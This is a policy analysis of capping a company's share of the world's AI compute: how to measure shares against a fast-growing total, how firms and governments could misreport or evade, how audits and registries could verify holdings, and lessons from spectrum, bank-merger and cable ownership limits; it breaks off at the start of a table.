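### One company at 8.5%, 10.6% or 14.2%

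OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is 8.5% of the 20 million sold. If only 16 million of those are working, its share is 10.6%, and if only 12 million are, it is 14.2%. OpenAI would therefore comply with a 10% cap if the law counted all chips sold, but break it if the law counted only working chips. Its share is above 10% whenever the total counted is below 17 million, and the number of working chips would be below that if chips take longer than about ten weeks to go from sale to operation.

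OpenAI's own capacity is also uncertain. It would be about 25% larger, and at most 50% larger, if the law counted the chips that cloud partners use to run its models. The table combines these uncertainties.

| What counts as OpenAI's capacity | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million working | Share of 12 million working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million, if its power figure covers whole sites | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
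| 1.7 million, the central estimate | 8.5% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.1 million, with 25% for cloud partners | 10.6% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| 2.6 million, with 50% for cloud partners | 12.8% | 15.9% | 21.3% |

OpenAI exceeds a 10% cap in every column if the 25% is included. Without it, the company would presumably argue for using the total of 20 million.

Dividing OpenAI's 1.7 million chips by all chips sold would be hard to defend. The 1.7 million comes from the power capacity of data centers, so it represents chips that are more or less installed, whereas the total sold includes chips not yet installed.

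The problem mostly disappears when a regulator counts the company's chips and the world's chips the same way. By the end of 2025, Google had bought about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or 25%. If chips start working one quarter after they are sold, Google had about 4 million of the 16 million in use, which is also 25%.

### How fast a figure ages

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it grows 2.5- to 3-fold during 2026, it will rise from the 20 million at the end of 2025 to between 50 and 60 million at the end of 2026.

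If a regulator publishes a world total once a year and divides each company's current capacity by it, a company that appears to hold 10% actually holds less, because the total has grown since the count.

| Age of the world total | Actual share if the world grows 2.5-fold a year | Actual share if it grows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 months | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| 12 months | 4.0% | 3.3% |

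By the end of the year, a nominal 10% cap would effectively be a 3% or 4% cap, so legislators who wanted a moderate rule would have accidentally passed a very strict one.

A new estimate can contain old data. When Epoch AI published its total of over 15 million in January 2026, Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to October 2025. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of that total but 8.5% of the later estimate for the end of 2025.

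A regulator could avoid the mismatch by using last year's figures for the company too, but then it would miss companies growing unusually fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If a company's capacity grew at that rate while the world's grew 2.5-fold a year, its share could rise from 9% to just over 10% in one quarter.

A regulator also can't safely fill the gap by assuming smooth growth. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

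### What a legal definition would have to fix

A law would need to list the chips that count and use the same list for the company and for the world. Meta, for example, has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design, which Epoch AI doesn't track. If a regulator counted them as Meta's but took the world total from Epoch, it would overstate Meta's share.

The list also has to specify when a chip starts to count. For a cap on owners, the date of delivery to the final owner seems best, because there is paperwork for it and a company couldn't stay under the cap by leaving chips in a warehouse. A cap on users would have to count chips from installation, since they can't be used before then. In both cases, the regulator should measure the company's compute and the world total on the same day and, given the growth rates above, at least every quarter.

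The unit has to include a numerical precision, such as peak 8-bit operations per second, and a rule for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed of those chips. This is sensible for research, but it counts them at half the value they would have under a 16-bit rule. Someone also needs the power to change the unit when developers change how they compute. Otherwise chipmakers could design products that score low on the legal measure but perform well in practice, as Nvidia did with the H20.

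It also matters whose estimate is used. Epoch AI warns that its work can't replace the industry research that firms sell privately. A government could instead order chipmakers to report their sales, though they might not report honestly. The United States is in an unusually good position to do this, because American companies design almost all the chips in Epoch's count and the two Chinese companies account for under 4%. Mandatory reports would have prevented the Trainium2 error. They would be less useful for tracing who ended up with the chips, particularly the smuggled ones.

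Even an official total would have a margin of error, so the law should say which figure in the range to use. If the regulator estimated that between 14 and 19 million H100-equivalents were working, OpenAI's 1.7 million would be between 8.9% and 12.1% of the total. Using the top of the range would give companies the benefit of the doubt, which seems fair if breaking the cap could force a company to sell billions of dollars of hardware. But under a 10% cap, a company could then hold 1.9 million, and if the true total were 14 million, its actual share would be almost 14%.

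## Checking compliance when firms have reason to mislead

Under a share cap, many of the companies and governments supplying numbers for an estimate of the world's computing would have reason to want it to be wrong, because a wrong figure could save them billions of dollars or hold back a rival. Epoch AI has no such incentive when it makes its own estimate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to hide a violation of an AI rule. A company can lie about what it did with declared computing, secretly run extra work on a cluster that inspectors know about, or use a cluster they don't know about. A company that chose carefully would use the method that is hardest to detect, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part.

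### What an inspector needs to see

An inspector can check a fixed training threshold one developer at a time, in principle using only that developer's logs, chip-hours and cloud bills. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which an inspector can convert to a number of operations. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. A developer that used only 10 million H100-hours can't have completed that run, even at the chips' full 8-bit speed.

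That conclusion holds only if the records are complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors have to verify how much computing a company has as well as how the company uses it. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland is writing about proposals to slow AI development, but the same applies to a training threshold.

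Checking a cap on owners requires no logs, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. The inspector needs to know how many chips the company has and how many everyone else has, including rivals and governments outside the inspector's jurisdiction. That means searching much more widely, though for a much simpler fact. A cap on owners avoids most of the unsolved technical problems that Baker and colleagues list, because they concern what a chip computed.

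An owner cap could start with a count of chips, which is a real advantage at the moment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying workloads aren't ready to deploy. If countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites.

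Companies may also object less to reporting what they own. Baker and colleagues consider such reports less sensitive than reports of how they use it, which would cover a laboratory's models and algorithms. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Who gains from a false report

Under a training threshold, a developer wants its own count to be low, and nobody else's figures affect the result. A share cap gives many more people a reason to lie, because each firm's share also depends on everyone else's figures.

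| Who | Helpful false report | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company at the cap | Fewer chips of its own, or more elsewhere | Its share looks smaller |
| Rival below the cap | Fewer chips of its own | The capped company's share looks larger |
| Chipmaker | More sales to small owners | Its biggest customers may buy more |
| Government hiding chips | Fewer chips in its country | The total looks smaller and everyone else's share larger |

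Suppose a company is at a 10% cap, with 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If it hides 200,000 of them, it appears to have 1.8 million out of 19.8 million, or 9.1%. To reach the same share by exaggerating everyone else's holdings, it would have to invent 2 million chips. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore begin with the company's own data centers.

A firm would also find it hard to report nonexistent chips without help. A chipmaker would have to record false sales, which would then appear in the revenue it reports to investors and tax authorities. Chip owners friendly to the firm could more easily keep scrapped chips on their books.

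A government has the simpler option of reporting nothing. If it hides 1 million of the 20 million, the official total falls to 19 million and the company with 2 million appears to have 10.5%. Four companies in that position would each have to sell 100,000 H100-equivalents, even though the world's actual total hasn't changed.

This works only if the regulator calculates the total from owners' reports. If it counts chips when manufacturers sell them, a government can hide where its Nvidia chips are, but they stay in the total. Only chips made in that government's own country would be missing. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips were just under 4% of the world total at the end of 2025, so missing all of them would make a company with 10% of the total appear to have 10.4%. If hidden chips ever made up a fifth of the total, the same company would appear to have 12.5%, a serious distortion.

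### Sales records and chip registries

A chip registry is a list of every AI chip with its owner and location. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small sample. If 5% of a company's registered chips are not where they should be, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^100). If only 1% are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the company has 100,000 chips or 2 million.

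Sampling can't find a chip that was never on the list, so registration has to start with the manufacturer. For chips sold before the registry existed, the regulator would have to rely on old sales records and owners' declarations. Those chips' share of the world's stock would shrink quickly, to at most 16% after two years if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

A registry may also identify a chip's legal owner without identifying who controls that owner, which is one of the main problems for a share cap. Baker and colleagues don't claim to solve this, since they focus on rules about models, data and code and not on who owns AI companies.

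Company accounts are a useful but rough cross-check. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went on chips at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, it would pay for about 2.3 million of them running all quarter, but only 1.5 million at $3 an hour. An auditor could narrow this range by checking the contracts, which outsiders can't see.

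### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Airlines have to check who their passengers are, and banks keep records that help governments trace illegal payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would give cloud providers a similar job. Providers would keep records of who uses their computing, verify some of what customers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. (They would also protect models from theft.)

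A compute provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data what kind of work a customer is doing, such as training or inference, and how much computing it takes. That is most of what a regulator needs to check a training threshold. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

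The method works less well when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google trains models on its own chips, so no outside supplier has a separate set of bills. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but the regulator would then rely on one part of a company to report on another. Even separate companies may be too close for independent reporting, since several big providers have partnerships with the laboratories that rent from them.

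Customers could also move to a country with laxer rules, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on several governments adopting it. Working through providers does have one advantage over export controls. Egan and Heim note that a provider can shut off a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

If a cap applied to users of compute, cloud records would be the best evidence of how much each company has. A cap on owners would instead mean inspecting the biggest cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, might be a reliable source on how many chips OpenAI rents, but it would have an obvious interest in understating how many it owns.

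### Satellites and electricity

A large data center is hard to hide because of its size and heat. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help inspectors find undeclared sites, but they can't show who controls the chips or what the chips are computing.

Baker and colleagues treat satellites only as a supplement, because a determined government could build data centers underground or underwater. But hiding a site this way involves more people. Few companies know how to build one underwater, for example, and their employees might reveal the project.

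Electricity use indicates how much compute a government could hide. One million hidden H100-equivalents would need 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at the 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's figures. They would change the world total of 20 million by only 5%. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 13 megawatts and could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

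Hiding a forbidden training run is therefore much easier than hiding enough chips to distort a share cap. A government could make the hidden chips harder to detect by spreading them over many small sites, but it would still have to obtain a million of them.

Power meters can help check what a company is doing inside a known data center. If the chips use more power or time than the declared work should need, the company may also be running something else. These checks are approximate, so small violations can fall within the margin of error.

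### Audits inside a company

On-site auditors can see much more than outsiders, but they may not be able to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluators had unusual access and could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

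Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence. An audit of chip holdings should be easier to publish, because its main result is one number. But under a share cap, a rival's legal limit depends on that number, so rivals would want to know how the auditor reached it.

Anthropic has published some figures on how it uses its compute. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to verify such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

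The most detailed public plan for this kind of audit comes from Larsen and Dean, whose proposed limit on capabilities research would need one. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and who ran it. For research, it also records the code and data, and which other jobs this one started.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, estimates how much computing sat idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from everything else.
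3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could withstand companies that are trying to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. The system is still a proposal, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

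The main worries are work that a company does on outside computers and capabilities research that it labels as something else. Both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. One proposal is to have companies publish their breakdown of compute use somewhere that carries legal liability, so that executives have a reason to check it themselves.

If the error in a company's total were also 6%, the scheme would measure that total accurately enough for a share cap. A company measured at 10% of the world total would really have between about 9.4% and 10.6%, if the world total were right. But the logs record which chips a company uses, not which it owns, and they don't cover the rest of the world.

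Checking a training threshold requires a more accurate audit, because one that is correct to within 6% could still miss an entire frontier training run. For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents, 6% is 120,000, which could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days.

Other methods are meant to close this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for a cluster's operator to prove that it ran no undeclared work there, using evidence the operator can't tamper with. The method covers only known clusters, so someone would still have to look for unknown ones.

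Employees might report violations that the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a secret training run if the law protected and rewarded them. But hiding chips behind another company could involve far fewer people, perhaps a handful of lawyers and accountants.

### Avoiding a training threshold

The easiest way to avoid a threshold is to stop just below it. A developer that trains with 9.9 × 10^25 operations hasn't broken any law and may simply not have needed more. It becomes a problem when developers choose the accounting method that gives the lowest figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles meant to prevent such gaming without discouraging safety work. A developer just under the threshold might otherwise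 skip some safety training because those operations would count toward its total.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways of reusing earlier computation. The best known is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Another is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting from nothing. A law could add the earlier model's operations to the new model's total. For distillation, it could limit this to students that come close to matching their teachers. Otherwise, every small model that learned from a 10^26-operation model would exceed the threshold, including the weak ones.

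Two companies can also stay under a threshold by dividing the training. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and hands it to another, which continues with 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but neither company exceeded the 10^26 threshold itself. Under California's definitions, it seems the model could be a frontier model without either company being a frontier developer. Counting affiliates' operations together would fix this for companies under common control. For independent companies, the law would need to treat anyone who knowingly finishes a model above the threshold as its developer.

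A developer can instead split one training run among several data centers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that publishing a threshold for identifying cloud customers shows them exactly how to avoid it, perhaps by using as few as three or four sites. The chips would have to keep exchanging updates over long distances, which is difficult, and the article described it as uncertain whether this would work across data centers with different owners.

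Splitting a training run across cloud providers makes it harder to notice but doesn't reduce the total that counts legally, because a training threshold covers the whole run wherever it takes place. If three providers each supply 4 × 10^25 operations, none of them sees a run above 10^26, so a regulator would have to combine their records. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this kind of splitting.

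### Avoiding a share cap

If a cap applies only to chips a company owns, the company can avoid it by leasing. Counting owned and leased chips together would prevent this, but the law would still have to say which leases count. A company that rents a data center for five years and decides everything that runs there is much like an owner, while a customer who rents chips for an afternoon is not. The law could count leases above a certain length, or count chip-hours over a whole quarter.

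Companies can also hold chips through affiliates. For example, a technology company might own 49% of four joint ventures, each with 500,000 H100-equivalents, and have the exclusive right to use the chips. A law that counts only majority-owned companies would attribute none of the 2 million H100-equivalents to the technology company. A control test would instead depend on who chooses the management, guarantees the debt and decides what the chips run. Similarly, Baker and colleagues treat chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

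Control tests are harder to apply than a 50% ownership rule, and companies will argue about them in court. But any fixed percentage gives companies a reason to stop just below it, so a share cap probably needs both. Majority ownership could settle the easy cases, and the control test could cover the rest.

The easiest way for a company to avoid a cap is to reduce its holdings just before they are counted. Suppose the limit is 2 million chips and the regulator counts holdings on the last day of each quarter. A company could own 3 million for 80 days, sell 1 million to a friendly bank for the last ten, and then buy them back. The regulator would count 2 million, although the company's average over the quarter was 2.9 million. The chips would not have to move, since only the paperwork changes. Counting the average daily holdings instead would remove most of the benefit, and the law could also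 ignore any sale that comes with a promise to buy back.

### How accurate the total has to be

Much of the world total can therefore be verified, though not easily. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general case that computing is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. For the chips American companies design, a government could demand sales records and check samples. For chips that an uncooperative government makes and keeps at home, a regulator would have to rely on estimates from intelligence, electricity use and imported parts, and might never be able to confirm them.

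How much this matters depends on how close companies are to the cap. The table shows which owners a regulator could confidently place above or below a 10% cap if their measured shares could be too high or too low by each factor. It is based on the owners' estimated shares at the end of 2025.

| Possible error in a company's share | Clearly over | Unclear | Clearly under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | None | Oracle |
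| 1.2-fold | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Meta | Oracle |
| 1.5-fold | Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Meta | Oracle |

A cap in force would be harder to police than this table suggests, because companies would grow until they were just under the limit, and no realistic audit could distinguish a 9.9% share from a 10.1% share. That seems tolerable, since a company with 10.1% of the world's computing is hardly more powerful than one with 9.9%, and the regulator could ask for an explanation or investigate before ordering a company to sell.

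An error of about 10% in a company's share seems acceptable for a ceiling, since the world total grows by that much in about five weeks at 2.5-fold growth a year. A 1.5-fold error is too large, because a company with 15% could pass as having 10%. For a trigger that brings extra supervision, an error of 20% would probably be acceptable.

Hidden chips alone would produce a 1.1-fold error if they made up about 9% of the world total. All the AI chips that Huawei and Cambricon sold in 2024 and 2025 make up less than half that share, so a 10% cap looks feasible for now. The cap would become much less feasible if China's chip production grew faster than the rest of the world's and its government refused to report it.

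## Share limits in banking, radio spectrum and cable television

American regulators have limited companies' shares in other industries for decades. Wireless carriers once faced a cap on the radio spectrum they could hold, and cable companies faced a limit on their share of television subscribers, but neither rule is still in force. Banks still face a limit on mergers, and the largest must hold extra capital that depends partly on their share of world banking. In all four cases, the regulator could get the total from licenses or from reports companies had to file.

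### A spectrum cap that became a screen

Mobile phones communicate over bands of radio frequencies, and a carrier with more of them can handle more traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses these bands and measures them in megahertz (MHz). From 1994 it allowed a carrier to hold no more than 45 MHz in any one area across three types of mobile license. Together the three types covered roughly 180 MHz, so the cap was about a quarter of the total, although it wasn't written as a percentage.

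The cap lasted less than nine years. According to *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (FCC, 2012), the FCC raised it from 45 MHz to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999, then to 55 MHz everywhere while phasing it out, and ended it on January 1, 2003. The commissioners voted for the phase-out in November 2001. Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were all close to the 45 MHz limit in several markets at the time, according to *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001), and all three welcomed the change.

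Since 2004 the FCC has instead used a screen. If a purchase would leave a carrier with about a third or more of the spectrum suitable and available for mobile service in a local market, the FCC looks more closely at competition there. The screen is based on a share of spectrum rather than an absolute amount, and reaching it prompts a review rather than automatically blocking the purchase.

The screen changes whenever the FCC revises the list of bands that count. The table shows the main steps, reconstructed from the bands that the FCC added and removed in a 2014 order (FCC 2014) and the totals it used in a May 2026 order.

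| Change | Total that counts | One third |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2014 order | 452 MHz | 151 MHz |
| The order adds 151 MHz and removes 22.5 MHz | 580.5 MHz | 194 MHz |
| An auction of former television frequencies adds 70 MHz, and other bands add 92.5 MHz | 743 MHz | 248 MHz |
| Two bands near 3,500 MHz add 380 MHz | 1,123 MHz | 374 MHz |
| A planned auction adds 160 MHz | 1,283 MHz | 428 MHz |

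The FCC applies its "one third" screen loosely, setting the trigger at 385 MHz out of a total of 1,123 MHz, or just over 34%. A carrier that has held 200 MHz since 2014 would have been over the screen then and would be at about half of it now. The old cap of 45 MHz would be 4% of today's total.

The FCC's *Upper C-Band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026) explains that Congress requires the agency to finish the planned auction by July 4, 2027. The new spectrum will enter the screen only after the auction closes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026). This timing is sensible because adding the spectrum a year early would raise every carrier's allowance before anyone held the new licenses.

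Carriers disliked that the limit kept changing. In remarks quoted in the FCC's 2012 document, AT&T complained that "we don't know how much spectrum we're allowed to hold." Verizon urged the FCC to count more bands, which would have raised the screen for every carrier, including Verizon. A company near a compute cap would have the same reason to argue for a broad definition of an AI chip.

Sprint and T-Mobile objected that the FCC's spectrum screen treated all spectrum as equally valuable. Signals below 1,000 MHz travel farther and pass through walls better, so a carrier with a lot of low-frequency spectrum can cover a rural area more cheaply. In 2014 the FCC responded with a second test. It gives a purchase extra scrutiny if the deal would leave a carrier with about a third of the low-frequency spectrum, currently 68 of 204 MHz. A compute cap could similarly use two tests, one for a chip's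 arithmetic speed and one for its memory.

In practice the screen has been a mild rule. The May 2026 order approved AT&T's purchase of licenses from EchoStar, a satellite company, even though the deal put AT&T over the general screen in 10 local markets, which have less than 1% of the US population, and over the low-frequency screen in 354 markets, which have about 65%. The FCC explained that its screens "are not a hard cap" and that Verizon and T-Mobile still had plenty of spectrum in those markets.

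The industry also became much more concentrated after the cap ended. Six national carriers had about 79% of subscribers in December 2003, and ten years later four carriers had 97%. This was partly because ending the cap removed an obstacle to mergers, though carriers had other reasons to merge. AT&T Wireless, which merged with Cingular in 2004, had been near the cap in several markets in 2001. If the cap had still been in place, the merged company would probably have had to sell licenses wherever the two networks overlapped.

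The FCC still set an absolute limit on one of the new bands, a temporary 40 MHz per carrier. It waived that limit for AT&T in a December 2025 order, shortly before the limit expired. It has set no advance limit for the coming auction.

### The 10% limit on financial mergers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids a merger or acquisition that would leave one financial company with more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. The Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2021) lists what counts as a financial company, including banks, their holding companies, foreign banking organizations, and other firms that a federal council has designated for supervision.

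Liabilities has a special meaning here. For most large firms, the law takes risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more, and subtracts the firm's regulatory capital. The Federal Reserve then calculates the total in three steps, which the Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2024) describes:

1. It adds up the liabilities of all US financial companies on December 31, along with the US liabilities of foreign ones, mostly from reports that the companies have to file anyway.
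2. It averages this sum with the one for the previous December 31.
3. It publishes the average, usually in June, and the figure applies from July 1 until the following June 30.

Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026) gives the latest total as $23,847,731,488,000. Until the end of June 2027, therefore, no merger may create a company with more than about $2.38 trillion of liabilities. (The law allows exceptions for takeovers of failing banks.)

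The total changes slowly and can fall. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015) put it at about $21.63 trillion in 2015, so it has risen by only 10% in eleven years. The Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2020) gave $21.23 trillion, lower than in 2015. The total had risen to $23.69 trillion in the Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2023), then fell to about $23.2 trillion in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Caps Bank Mergers at 10% of $23 Trillion Debt Pile* (2025).

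The Federal Reserve's notices on the limit mention only mergers and acquisitions, and a bank that passes 10% by attracting more customers breaks no rule. PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026) wrongly describes the rule as forbidding companies to "merge or grow" past the limit.

A share limit is more practical for mergers than for internal growth. Companies plan a merger in advance, so they and the regulator can check the resulting share before it happens. A limit on internal growth would require constant monitoring, and a bank at the limit might have to turn away depositors. It might even have to shrink because other banks had shrunk, just as a company under a percentage cap on AI compute might have to when others scrap their chips. Congress took the same approach in 1994, when it stopped banks from merging across state lines if the combined bank would hold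 more than 10% of the nation's deposits.

The limit applies only to mergers, so it does not restrain a bank that is already huge or grows quickly on its own. A cap on AI compute that applied only to mergers would have the same gap.

### Two scores for the same banks

The largest American banks must also hold extra capital, meaning more money from shareholders that can absorb losses. This surcharge depends on how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system. The Federal Reserve calculates two scores for each bank and uses the one that gives the higher surcharge.

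Both scores start from amounts such as the bank's total exposures and its dealings with other financial firms. Method 1, which follows an international standard, divides each amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Method 2 multiplies each amount by a fixed coefficient and adds a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money that lenders such as investment funds can withdraw quickly in a panic.

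Suppose a bank has $3 trillion of exposures out of a world total of $75 trillion, a 4% share. If every bank grows by half, its share and its Method 1 score stay the same, but its Method 2 score rises by half. If the bank stays the same size while others shrink and the world total falls to $60 trillion, its share rises to 5%, but its Method 2 score doesn't change.

The Federal Reserve adopted the fixed coefficients in 2015 mainly to make the surcharge more predictable. A bank can work out its Method 2 score from its own accounts. Its Method 1 score also depends on what foreign banks do and on exchange rates, since a fall in the euro makes European banks look smaller in dollars. Another advantage is that banks can all lower their Method 2 scores by becoming less risky together, whereas Method 1 measures only their relative positions.

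The regulators knew that ordinary economic growth and inflation would push scores up even if no bank became more dangerous, because the coefficients came from 2012 and 2013 data. The Federal Reserve promised to review the coefficients periodically but did not change them for more than a decade.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to change them. Orrick (2026) describes the plan as a one-time cut by a factor of 1.2, followed by yearly adjustments for growth in nominal GDP, the dollar value of everything the economy produces. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks*, the factor of 1.2 corresponds to a 20-percentage-point gap between the growth of Method 2 and Method 1 scores since late 2019. The Federal Reserve thus used the relative score (Method 1) to decide how far the fixed one (Method 2) had drifted.

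The yearly adjustment would use average growth over three years, and the coefficients would stay the same if that average was negative. Sullivan & Cromwell quotes Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, as calling it critical to index the surcharge to nominal GDP rather than consumer prices. Nominal GDP includes real growth as well as inflation. If prices rise 2% a year and the economy grows another 2%, the score of a bank that grows only as fast as the economy would rise slowly under a price index but not under a GDP index.

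Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) projects that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest banks, wants a larger cut. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, it argues that the nominal economy has grown 91% since 2012, and that dividing the coefficients by all of that growth would lower the average surcharge to 1.7%. Method 1 alone would give 1.4%.

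The argument has some merit, though the Forum's members would save a lot of money if regulators accepted it. If a bank's danger depends on its size relative to the economy, the coefficients should have fallen every year since 2012. The argument's weak point is that it assumes the original surcharges were right. A regulator who thought them too low in 2015 would have been happy to let growth raise them. A legislator adjusting an old compute threshold would face the same problem, because they could calculate how to restore its original strictness but not whether that strictness was ever correct.

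The banks also disagree with one another. The current Method 2 score divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, and the proposal would remove that division. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. This is likely because JPMorgan and Bank of America make far more loans, so they have larger risk-weighted assets and benefit more from the division.

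*Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the new framework. The Fed is also considering whether to update the fixed dollar thresholds in its other rules every five years. Updating them once a decade has been too slow for banking, which grows at roughly the pace of the economy.

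### Why the 30% cable limit failed in court

In 1992 Congress was worried that a big cable company could make a new television channel fail by refusing to carry it. It told the FCC to limit how many subscribers one cable company could reach, but let the agency choose the limit. The FCC chose 30%, which from 1999 it measured as a share of all households that paid for television by cable, satellite or similar services.

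The FCC justified the number with some simple arithmetic:

- A new channel needs about 15 million subscribers to survive. That was just under 20% of the roughly 80 million at the time.
- A channel typically reaches only half the subscribers of the companies that agree to carry it, so companies serving 40% of the market have to be open to it.
- If the two largest companies both refuse, they can have no more than 60% of subscribers between them, or 30% each.

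In Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the final step because the FCC had no real evidence that the two largest companies would act together to exclude a channel. If each refused it independently, that was an editorial choice the law didn't allow the FCC to prevent. If only one company refuses, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 60%.

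The judges demanded strong evidence because the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers cable companies' choices about what to show. They also told the FCC to consider satellite television, because a cable company's power depends on whether customers can leave as well as on how many it has. A company that drops a popular channel may lose subscribers to a satellite service.

The FCC adopted the 30% cap again in December 2007, using a revised calculation. In Comcast v. FCC (2009) the same court ruled that the cap was arbitrary. By then satellite companies served about a third of subscribers, telephone companies had started to sell television over fiber, and there were several times as many channels as in 1992. The FCC hadn't shown that a cable company with more than 30% of subscribers could still threaten competition or variety. The court threw the rule out entirely, partly because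 the FCC had already had one chance to deal with satellite television.

The cases show that a particular percentage is hard to defend. Most arguments for one start from an absolute need, such as the 15 million subscribers a channel requires, which becomes a smaller share as the market grows. In a market of 100 million subscribers, 15 million is 15%, and the FCC's original arithmetic would have allowed the two largest companies 35% each.

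AI computing grows so quickly that this problem would appear within a year. If a new AI laboratory needed 1 million H100-equivalents to compete with the leaders, that would have been 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and it would be 2% once the stock reached 50 million. The laboratory's needs would presumably grow too, but nobody knows whether at the same rate. If they grew more slowly, the case for a strict cap would weaken every year.

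A percentage cap also doesn't adjust to changes in competition. The 30% limit moved with the number of subscribers, but it didn't account for the other providers they could now choose. A share cap on computing would adjust to the number of chips in the world, but someone would still have to reconsider the percentage if switching between cloud providers became easier or models needed less computing to run.

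However, the rulings are weaker evidence against a compute cap than they may appear. Owning chips is much less clearly a form of speech than choosing television channels, so a court would probably ask for less evidence than in 2001, though a limit on using the chips to train or run models might bring the free-speech argument back. In 2000 the same court had also upheld the law that ordered a subscriber limit, and its later rulings rejected the number the agency chose.

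Congress wrote the 10% limit for bank mergers into the statute, so the Federal Reserve has never had to justify it. If Congress did the same for computing, the cap would avoid the kind of review that defeated the FCC in 2009, but only Congress could then change the percentage.

### Where the analogies break down

The biggest difference is speed.

| Total | Period | Growth over the period | Average yearly growth |
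|---|---|---|---|
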